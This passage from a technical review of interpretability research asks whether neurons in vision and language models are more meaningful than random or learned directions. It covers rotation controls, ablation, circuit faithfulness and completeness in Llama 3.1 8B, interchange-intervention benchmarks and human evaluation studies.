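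The control matches the size of the change only on average over the whole layer. The units at the top of the ranking may be those with the largest activations, and no random direction is likely to be as extreme. Part of the gap could therefore come from differences in activation size between neurons. Matching the size of the change for each neuron would settle this.

The paper also found that two common training techniques weaken the link between units and classes. Batch normalisation reduced the class-specific damage from removing units in all convolutional layers. Channel dropout, which randomly switches off half of conv5's units during training, reduced the damage from removing any unit in that layer. Network Dissection also found far fewer interpretable units there. The network trained with dropout was only 2% less accurate, so it could do the task nearly as well with less specialised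 neurons.

### Finding a circuit for subject-verb agreement

Removing one neuron at a time can miss computations that many neurons share. A circuit is a small set of units that is enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta language model with 32 layers of 14,336 MLP neurons each.

The task is subject-verb agreement. Each example pairs two sentence beginnings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The parent", which calls for "is", and "The parents", which calls for "are". Harder versions put other nouns between the subject and the verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like". The measure m is the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the other form. For each of four sentence types, the researchers chose the circuit using 300 pairs and tested it on 40 others.

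To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. They also did the reverse, setting the circuit's own units to their averages and computing the same ratio, which they call completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose that m is 4 for the whole model and 0.5 with everything averaged. If the circuit alone gives 3.3, its faithfulness is 2.8/3.5 = 0.8. If the model without the circuit gives 0.85, the completeness is 0.1.

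Testing every possible set of neurons is impossible, so the researchers estimated each neuron's importance from gradients and kept the highest-scoring ones. They compared two estimates:

- Integrated gradients multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the average gradient of m at several points along the way. They used 10 points, each of which needs its own backward pass through the model.
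- RelP computes a single gradient in a simplified copy of the model. The copy treats the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the activation function's multiplier as constants. What remains of an MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, and a plain gradient would count their product twice, so RelP halves it.

Both estimates serve only to choose the neurons. The tests of faithfulness and completeness run on the original model.

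### As sparse as sparse autoencoders

Earlier circuit studies usually compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output, but Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves. At comparable faithfulness, circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. With integrated gradients, SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits. With RelP, this difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions in the sentence as two, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

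The experiment used published SAEs with eight times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. SAE circuits could also include the SAE's reconstruction error as an extra unit, which neuron circuits don't need because neurons are the model's actual activations. The results were similar in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in a version of the experiment that chose circuits without paired sentences.

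However, the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. When they also selected the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness.

### From Dallas to Austin

The researchers then studied how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers 50 two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had importance scores above a threshold. They selected 23 of these with especially meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match those that Anthropic researchers had found in a different model, using learned directions instead of neurons.

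To test the groups, they multiplied all the activations in one group by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capital of another state. One "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

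These interventions show that the chosen neurons affect the answer, but not what share of the circuit is readable, because the researchers picked 23 of 257 neurons partly for their descriptions. They also report no comparison with changes of the same size along random directions. Such changes might also disturb the answer, but they are unlikely to replace Austin with another state capital so neatly.

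### Neurons whose use differs from their description

The same paper gives a clear example of how much a neuron's description can differ from its role. The researchers gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and computed each neuron's importance for each answer. They used the area under the curve to measure how well these importance scores separated sums with a given last digit from all other sums.

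| Last digit of the sum | Neuron | Area under the curve | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Layer 21, neuron 10677 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| 2 | Layer 28, neuron 11237 | 0.998 | A token before some indication, truncated in the paper's table |
| 7 | Layer 28, neuron 10436 | 0.990 | Years in texts about US presidents |

Each of these neurons affects the answer mainly when the sum ends in one particular digit, which a reader would not guess from its description. The search covered many neurons, so some high values could be luck. To check, the researchers also looked for neurons tied to the remainder after dividing the sum by 3, 7 or 9, which should play no part in decimal addition. Those values stayed close to chance, between 0.4 and 0.6.

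### A rotated basis would complete the comparison

The subject-verb experiments compare MLP neurons, MLP outputs, attention outputs, the residual stream and SAE latents, but they don't test a random rotation of the MLP neurons. The results therefore show that neurons are as good as SAE latents for building small circuits, but not how much better neurons are than arbitrary directions in the same layer.

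The total importance of a layer does not depend on the basis. To a first approximation, it is the inner product of the gradient g and Δ, the change in the neurons' activations between the two sentences. A rotation Q preserves this inner product but changes how it is divided among the coordinates. Suppose that Δ = (3, 0, 0) and g = (1, 1, 1) in the three-neuron layer. The neurons' importance scores are 3, 0 and 0, so the first neuron alone is a perfect circuit. With the rotation matrix from the earlier example, QΔ = (2, 2, −1) and Qg = (1, 1, 1), so the scores are 2, 2 and −1. These also add up to 3, but no smaller set of coordinates gives that total. The two highest scores add up to 4, which gives a faithfulness of 4/3 and a completeness of −1/3.

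If only a few of a layer's 14,336 neurons carry the signal for agreement, rotating the neurons should make the circuit much larger. If the signal is already spread over the layer in no particular pattern, the circuit should stay about the same size. The hundredfold gap between neurons and MLP outputs favours the first outcome, because the output coordinates are mixtures of neurons. But MLP outputs also have fewer coordinates, and the important ones are concentrated in the last two layers, unlike the important neurons. Both differences could contribute to the gap, and a rotation would be an easy way to isolate the effect of mixing.

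### Neurons, SAE latents and learned directions as handles

Another way to test a set of coordinates is to see whether it controls a particular step of a computation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of language models, does this with interchange interventions, which copy part of the model's activations from its run on one input into its run on another.

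For example, the sum 17 + 25 requires carrying a one, and 30 + 47 does not. If some coordinates store whether to carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. For perpendicular directions v_j in a chosen set, the edited activation vector is

h′ = h + Σ_j (⟨h*, v_j⟩ − ⟨h, v_j⟩) v_j,

where h comes from the first problem and h* from the second. The score is the percentage of such pairs in which the model gives the predicted answer.

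The benchmark compares neurons, principal components, SAE latents and directions that distributed alignment search (DAS) learns to maximise the score. For the first three, a training procedure selects which ones to copy. The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. "Answer" is the letter the model should output in a multiple-choice science question, and "position" is where the right choice appears in the list.

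| Coordinates | Answer, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Answer, Llama 3.1 8B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions (DAS) | 88 (94) | 76 (88) | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 82 (99) | 63 (80) | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 78 (98) | 64 (81) | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
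| SAE latents | 70 (89) | 54 (70) | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

SAE latents had a lower average than neurons in every column. The learned directions had the highest average in five of the six columns, although neurons in the best layer beat them in three. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons for locating these variables, and that directions learned with supervision are best.

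Here "neuron" means any coordinate of a hidden vector. These tests used the residual stream, so they provide little evidence about MLP neurons. The result also applies to sets of coordinates rather than individual ones, since the training procedure can select any number of them. Principal components form a rotated basis of the same space, though the rotation isn't random, and in the best layer they came within two points of the neurons in every column. This suggests that many bases would do about as well, but the comparison didn't include a random rotation to test this. The other half of the benchmark, which tests circuits made of larger parts such as attention heads, does include random controls.

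*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), on a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial gains for methods that use non-linear functions to locate variables. There are more effective ways to manipulate variables than through single coordinates, but a more flexible method can also do more of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence about how the model stores a variable.

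### Rotating the weights of a single neuron

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) presents ROTATE, a method that applies a different kind of rotation to the weights connecting one MLP neuron to the residual stream. Multiplying such a weight vector by the matrix that turns the stream into next-token scores gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. High kurtosis in these numbers means that the neuron strongly affects the scores of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest.

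In Llama-2-7B, the median kurtosis of neurons that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept was at the 90th percentile of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers. In OLMo-7B, it was at the 95th. ROTATE searches for rotated copies of a neuron's weight vector that have high kurtosis, and penalises copies rotated too far from the original. It repeats the search 50 times, each time hiding the tokens it has already found. The resulting vectors are called vocabulary channels.

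A language model wrote 40 passages that match each channel's description and 40 that do not. A channel passed the test if the matching passages activated the neuron significantly more. Depending on the model and layer, 46% to 71% of the channels passed, compared with 33% to 49% of SAE latents chosen to match the same weights. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights weakened the neuron's response to the matching inputs while largely preserving its other responses. This is evidence that a single neuron can combine several separate functions, so even an important neuron may not be the simplest unit for describing the network.

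The rotations are optimised, so they are not a control for the neuron basis. The "random" row in the results, at 17% to 25%, is chance performance, and the kurtosis comparison uses random neurons, not random directions. A random direction need not have a kurtosis of 3. Its score for a token is roughly normal, with a standard deviation proportional to the length of that token's vector, so mixing vectors of different lengths gives heavier tails. If scores for half of the tokens had twice the standard deviation of the rest, the kurtosis would be 3 × 8.5/2.5² ≈ 4.1. Drawing random vectors of the same length as the neurons' weights and computing their kurtosis would show how much of the signal comes from the neurons rather than the vocabulary.

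## What a gap between neurons and random directions can prove

Researchers compare neurons with random directions by reading top-activating examples, counting concept detectors or removing units. These methods usually produce one number for a layer's neurons and another for random directions in the same layer. Drawing a conclusion from those numbers about how the network organises meaning requires several assumptions, which the published experiments meet to different degrees.

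### From a gap to a conclusion

Suppose a researcher scores directions by their overlap with a labelled concept or by an automated explanation score, and wants to test the hypothesis that the neuron basis is no different from a random basis on that score. The researcher rotates the layer at random k times and computes the average score of every basis, including the original. If the hypothesis is true, the neuron basis has the highest average with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 for one rotation, 1/11 for ten and 1/20 for nineteen.

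Zhou and colleagues rotated each of two AlexNets ten times. The probability of the neurons beating every rotation in both networks by chance would be 1/121. Bau and colleagues used a single rotation, so the neurons beating it would prove nothing by itself. But two random rotations of the same layer are unlikely to differ by close to 80%.

Each further step towards a claim about meaning needs its own premise:

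1. If researchers compute S in the same way for neurons and for other directions, a gap shows that the layer is not rotation-symmetric for S. Turning the axes changes the score.
2. If S also depends on meaning, and not on some other property that a rotation changes, the gap shows that the neurons are more meaningful than the random directions in the sample.
3. If the sample also covers the layer evenly, and does not keep repeating one dominant signal, the neurons are more meaningful than the layer's directions in general.
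4. If the gap recurs in networks with other starting weights, training data and architectures, it says something about trained networks as a class.

Szegedy and colleagues did not meet the first premise in 2013, because the people who captioned the images knew which rows came from neurons. The second premise is harder to check. For example, if a test asks readers to tell passages that activate a unit from passages that don't, ReLU neurons could score higher than random directions just because they are often inactive. The fourth premise fails for Network Dissection, because rotation lowers the number of detectors in AlexNet but raises it in ConvNeXt.

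### What a gap leaves open

Neurons can be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable basis. Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents two independent features of equal variance, along perpendicular directions that are 20° away from the neuron axes. Each neuron's correlation with the nearest feature is cos 20° ≈ 0.94. For a random direction, the angle to the nearest feature is anywhere from 0° to 45°, which gives an average correlation of 0.90. The neurons' correlation is higher than this average, but turning the axes by 20° to align with the features would raise it to 1.

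The same tilt produces a much larger gap in a wide layer. If each of 256 neurons were 20° away from its own feature, its correlation with that feature would still be 0.94, while a random direction's correlation with its best-matching feature would be only about 0.19. So even a very large gap doesn't rule out a better basis than the neurons.

A gap between neurons and random directions doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning. Shi and colleagues describe a layer with a single dimension that stores two features. For example, the coordinate can rise with one feature and fall with the other. A ReLU on the coordinate then recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second, almost perfectly if both features are rare. Any decoder without such a nonlinearity leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. If a larger layer had many coordinates like this one,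 a random rotation would spread each feature across many coordinates, and the test would correctly show that the original axes are special. But each of those axes would have two meanings, and a reader who looked only at its top-activating examples would see just one.

The gap alone also does not show what caused it. Training may have aligned features with neurons, or the activation function may have made neurons different from mixtures of neurons before any training.

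### What a tie can mean

If neurons and random directions score equally, the layer's features may not align with its neurons. But the scores can also be equal because the scoring method is insensitive to the difference or the sample is too small to show it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues describe how a score can miss a difference between neurons and arbitrary directions. They distinguish concepts that become steadily more common along some direction from local concepts, which exist only as clusters of similar sentences. If maths is a local concept, maths sentences don't become steadily more common along any direction. But if an arbitrary direction's top examples come from the maths cluster, a reader would still score it as highly as a neuron devoted to maths.

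Sample size also limits the BERT study. If annotators would find patterns for 92% of all neurons and 82% of all random directions, a study of that size would still report a tie about 79% of the time, compared with 95% if there were no difference. Someone who started out thinking these two possibilities equally likely should therefore raise the probability of "no difference" only from 50% to about 55% after seeing a tie.

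Researchers can check whether a score is sensitive by applying it to a layer where the answer is known. AlexNet's conv5 is a good candidate, since its neurons clearly outperform rotated units on labelled concepts and in removal experiments. If blinded readers of top images found no difference there, the method would be too insensitive, and its ties in other layers would be weak evidence that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable. Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing the best unit with the best rotated direction for five concepts, but they did not use blinded readers.

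### The main experiments side by side

The table below includes two studies that compared neurons with learned directions instead of random ones. Klindt and colleagues used an automated measure, and Colin and colleagues tested people in *Local vs distributed representations* (2024).

| Study | Model and layer | Activation function | Measure | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | AlexNet and a digit classifier | ReLU in AlexNet | Reading top images | Random directions | No visible difference |
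| Bau and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet, conv5 | ReLU | Unique concept detectors | One random rotation | 80% fewer after rotation |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2017 | Two other AlexNets, conv5 | ReLU | Unique concept detectors | Ten random rotations each | Significantly fewer after rotation |
| Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018 | AlexNet, conv5; ResNet18, last stage | ReLU | Accuracy lost on the worst-affected class | Rotated coordinates | Removing neurons did more damage |
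| Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021 | BERT, final hidden state | None | Two annotators reading top sentences | Random directions, random sentences | 80% for neurons, 82% for directions, 14% for random sentences |
| *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, 2022 | ResNet-50, residual output | ReLU | Concept detectors | Partial rotations | Fewer as rotation increases |
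| The same paper | ResNet-50 without the last ReLU, residual output | None | Concept detectors | Partial rotations | Level |
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M, residual stream | None | Automated explanation score | Random and learned directions | Neurons no better than random |
| De Varda and colleagues, 2026 | 12 language models, residual stream | None | Correlation with the best-matching axis of another model | Random rotations | 0.27 before rotation, 0.25 after |
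| Klindt and colleagues, 2023 | ResNet-50, an early layer | ReLU | Similarity of top images | Learned directions | Learned directions higher |
| Colin and colleagues, 2024 | ResNet-50, 43 layers | ReLU | People choosing the matching image | Learned directions | Learned directions higher |

The 2013 and 2017 studies both used AlexNet, which has ReLUs, so the activation function cannot explain why they disagree. The training data probably does not explain it either, because rotation reduced the number of detectors whether AlexNet was trained on ImageNet or on scenes. The most plausible cause is how the studies measured interpretability, since a direction can look coherent by eye and still match the labels poorly, as the rotated direction for heads did.

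Unlike the 2017 study, the 2021 BERT study relied on people reading top examples and used a hidden state with no activation function. Either difference would be enough to produce a tie between neurons and random directions, so we can't tell from this study which one did. Bolukbasi and colleagues also looked informally at layers 2 and 7 of BERT and believe the illusion occurs there too, but if they used the same kind of hidden state, it had no activation function in those layers either.

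Other rows help separate the two causes. Comparing the ResNet-50s with and without the last ReLU keeps the measure fixed, and the result suggests that the activation function matters, though the modified network had few detectors to lose. Cunningham and colleagues found a tie in a residual stream, using a different measure from the BERT study. De Varda and colleagues used far more data and found a small gap in the same kind of layer. These results are consistent if the axes of a residual stream are slightly special, but the effect is too small to detect in a study of 25 or even 150 directions.

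The choice of measure remains the best explanation for the disagreement between the 2013 and 2017 results, but it is unproven because no study in the table uses blinded readers on a ReLU layer.

### What to compare neurons with

Researchers usually draw random directions uniformly, so that no orientation is more likely than another. This sounds neutral, but it gives each part of the layer a weight that depends on its variance. Suppose that a layer's activations have 100 independent components, one with a variance of 100 and the other 99 with a variance of 1. A unit vector v with weights v₁, …, v₁₀₀ has an activation with variance

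100v₁² + v₂² + … + v₁₀₀².

Each squared weight is 1/100 on average, so the expected variance is 1 + 0.99 = 1.99. The large component contributes 1 of this, or about half. About a third of random directions get more than half of their variance from that component.

Random directions in this layer therefore tend to have similar activations. For example, if two nearly perpendicular directions each have a weight of 0.1 on the large component, their activations have a correlation of about 1/1.99 ≈ 0.5. If the large component separated photographs taken at night from those taken by day, many random directions would look like detectors for night or day. If that component were a single neuron, counting all detectors could then favour random directions, which may be what happened in ConvNeXt. If the large component had no meaning, it would obscure the other 99 components in most random directions.

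One response is to match the directions to the layer's covariance, which records how much the neurons vary and how they vary together. There are two ways to do this, with opposite effects. One is to draw v from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so directions along which the layer varies more are more likely. In the example, the large component then supplies about 99% of the expected variance (10,000 out of 10,099), and nearly all the directions are close to it. This version is useful in intervention experiments, which aim to push the activations in ways that occur in practice, but it is a poor sample of the layer's possible meanings.

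The alternative is to whiten the layer first, by dividing each principal component by its standard deviation, and then draw directions uniformly. Each of the 100 components then supplies 1% of the variance, but whitening also magnifies components that carry little except noise. Scaling every neuron to the same variance is simpler, but it helps only if the large component is itself a neuron, because a component spread over all the neurons would still dominate.

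The rows of a full random rotation are uniformly distributed directions, so it has the same problem with variance. But it keeps the number of coordinates the same, so the number of unique concepts can be compared before and after the rotation.

Researchers can also repeat the comparison in an untrained network to separate what the network has learned from what its architecture produces, which none of these controls does. If the untrained network's weights come from a normal distribution, the values just before a ReLU have no preferred axes, because rotating them gives an equally likely set of values. Just after the ReLU, neurons already differ from mixtures, because a neuron can be exactly zero for half of the inputs and a mixture of many neurons cannot. Researchers can credit the gap in a trained network to learning only if it is larger than the gap in the untrained one. De Varda and colleagues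 used this control in residual streams, where the gap before training was indistinguishable from zero.

Comparing neurons with learned directions instead measures how much more interpretable the best available axes are than the neurons. Besides scoring these directions on new data, researchers should run the same search on an untrained or rotated network to measure how much of the improvement comes from searching.

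### Learned directions in an early image layer

Klindt and colleagues looked for interpretable directions using K-means clustering, principal component analysis, independent component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders. K-means did best, with a mean interpretability index of −0.0159 (in arbitrary units, where higher is better), compared with −0.0188 for the best sparse autoencoder. The K-means directions also had a higher index than the layer's 256 neurons. Searching for 128, 256 or 512 clusters made no noticeable difference.

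To test whether the improvement came only from neurons that were already readable, they split the neurons at the median index and ran K-means on each half. The directions found in the two halves had about the same index, and in each half it was higher than the index of the neurons themselves. So the less readable neurons still carry information that people can recognise, but in combinations.

They also measured the index at points between clusters. It fell sharply on the way from one cluster centre to a distant one, then recovered at the other end. This drop would count against the "most directions" hypothesis if it showed that readable directions are unusual. It may not show that, because the researchers scored the images nearest to each point, not the images with the highest activation along a direction. A point halfway between two clusters may have a low index simply because its neighbours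 come from both.

The most important control was an untrained version of the network, which already showed the gap between neurons and clusters. In the untrained network, a simple property such as colour best predicted which images would activate a neuron or cluster. In the trained network, the best predictor was the image's category. The gap itself is therefore not evidence that training stores features in directions other than neurons, because images have their own cluster structure, which even random weights preserve.

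Klindt and colleagues applied the same method to brain recordings. Across 449 recording sites in the visual cortex of macaques and 1,379 images of faces and objects, clusters were again easier to interpret than single sites. An earlier study of 159 neurons from a face-selective area had concluded that single neurons encode separate, interpretable factors of a face. In that study's data, clusters involving several neurons matched such factors even better. As in the artificial network, comparing clusters with single neurons shows that neurons are not the best axes, but it does not show how neurons compare with random axes.

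### Learned directions judged by people

Colin and colleagues used human participants instead of the automated index, starting from 80 neurons in 43 layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations, which approximates each activation vector as a non-negative weighted sum of a few learned vectors. They kept the learned vector that was most often the strongest among the 300 images and ranked the images by their activation along it.

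Participants took the usual two-image test, where guessing would give 50% accuracy, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating images of each unit as examples. Each participant completed 40 trials, either all on neurons or all on learned directions. The researchers recruited 560 people through an online platform and excluded those who failed the practice trials or attention checks, which left 393 people and 15,720 responses across three experiments. The accuracy figures are from the 2024 preprint.

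| Experiment | People analysed | Neurons | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Strong and weak images matched by category | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Real images combined with synthetic ones | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The second experiment was designed to prevent a shortcut. If all the weakly activating images show monkeys and the strongly activating ones don't, a participant can succeed by noticing that the unit is not a monkey detector, without knowing what it does detect. So the researchers picked weakly activating images with the same mix of categories as the strongly activating ones, as far as the available images allowed. The advantage of learned directions grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points, though the difference between the two experiments was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Accuracy for neurons in the deepest layers fell sharply.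 Learned directions were significantly better in each of the three experiments (p = 0.04, p < 0.001 and p = 0.01), and their advantage increased with layer depth.

These are good data on whether people find some mixtures easier to interpret than neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that, because of superposition, interpreting neurons might be no more meaningful than interpreting arbitrary directions. Their experiments did not test this, because no participant saw a random direction.

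The selection procedure also favours the learned directions. Like K-means, it looks for a group of similar images, in this case among a neuron's top 300, so the learned directions are almost guaranteed to have coherent top images. Running the same procedure on the top 300 images of random directions would measure this effect. If the random directions improved as much as the neurons did, the procedure would be finding clusters that exist along any direction.

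Colin and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the learned directions. They set the activation of a neuron or learned direction to zero on the 300 images that activated it most, and recorded how much the network's score for each image fell. Removing learned directions lowered the score more than removing neurons did, except in the first block of layers. Part of this difference could arise because removing a direction may change the layer's activations more than removing a neuron does, and the researchers describe no control for this. For example, if five neurons have the values (3, 2, 2, 2, 2) and the learned direction points the same way as this vector, removing the direction moves the activations by a distance of 5, while removing the first neuron moves them by 3.

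### Concepts spread over several units

Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi found in 2018 that the choice of basis is only part of the difficulty. As Rombach, Esser and Ommer summarise the finding in *Making Sense of CNNs* (2020), a network encodes one concept as a pattern over several neurons, and one neuron helps encode several concepts. They also accept the 2017 result that neurons are more interpretable than a random basis, and see no conflict between the two findings.

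A comparison with random directions could find a gap even when a layer has more features than neurons, as in the earlier example of three features and two neurons. The features lie at 120° to one another. If the layer is rotated so that its first axis points along one of them, the second axis is 30° from another feature and 30° from the opposite of the third, so it responds to them with strengths of 0.87 and −0.87. No rotation gives each feature its own axis, but some rotations are still easier to interpret than others.

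Rombach and colleagues avoid this limit with a more flexible change of coordinates. They train an invertible neural network to translate a layer's activations, together with the information about the image that the layer has discarded, into groups of coordinates that each correspond to a named concept. They define a concept by examples, such as pairs of images in which both people smile or neither does. The translation loses no information, just as a rotation doesn't, but it can also bend the space, so we can infer less from its readable coordinates about how the original network arranged the concepts.

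### The case for neurons and the case for directions

Studying neurons has practical advantages. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* notes that working with neurons greatly reduces the complexity of a detailed analysis, since a layer has a fixed set of neurons but infinitely many other directions. Neurons also require no further training, and two teams that inspect neuron 221 of BERT are looking at the same object, whereas two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer can have different latents. In some layers, the symmetry of the ReLU gives a theoretical reason to study neurons, and the rotation and removal experiments in AlexNet provide empirical support. In language models, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons can be about as small as circuits of learned latents.

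Researchers who prefer directions have an argument about missed structure. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a small network that seems not to store its two inputs separately until the researcher changes the basis, and calls the first, negative conclusion spurious. An invented network with the same property takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes the hidden values

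h₁ = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and h₂ = −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

Both neurons mix the inputs, but 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ equals x₁, and 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ equals x₂. Suppose a researcher copies activations from a run with the inputs (1, 0) into a run with the inputs (0, 1), aiming to change x₁ from 0 to 1 while keeping x₂ at 1. Copying neuron 1 gives the hidden values (0.8, 0.8), which correspond to the inputs 0.16 and 1.12. Copying the activation along the direction (0.8, −0.6) gives exactly 1 and 1. Someone who tested only neurons would wrongly conclude that the layer does not represent x₁ separately from x₂.

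*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) traces the idea that concepts are patterns over many units to 1986 work by Paul Smolensky and others. It argues that interventions that assume each neuron has a unique role will inevitably miss more abstract representations. Its example is a network that solves a task about whether pairs of objects are equal. The network carries out a simple symbolic procedure exactly, but only in distributed representations.

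The argument is strongest in layers without an activation function, but it also applies to ReLU layers, since features need not line up with neurons there. In both kinds of layer, failing to find a concept in individual neurons is therefore weak evidence that the layer lacks it. A positive result for a learned direction also needs checking. The paper responds to Makelov and colleagues, who argued that interventions on learned directions can create an illusion of interpretability.

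A network with two neurons shows how a direction can mislead. Suppose neuron 1 has value 1 when a sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, but later layers ignore it. The output equals the value of neuron 2, which is 0 for every sentence. Copying the activation along the direction (0.71, 0.71) from a past-tense sentence into a present-tense one changes the hidden values from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. The direction appears to carry tense to the output, although tense doesn't affect the output for ordinary sentences. Removing or copying neurons one at a time would not produce this error, because neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 never changes.
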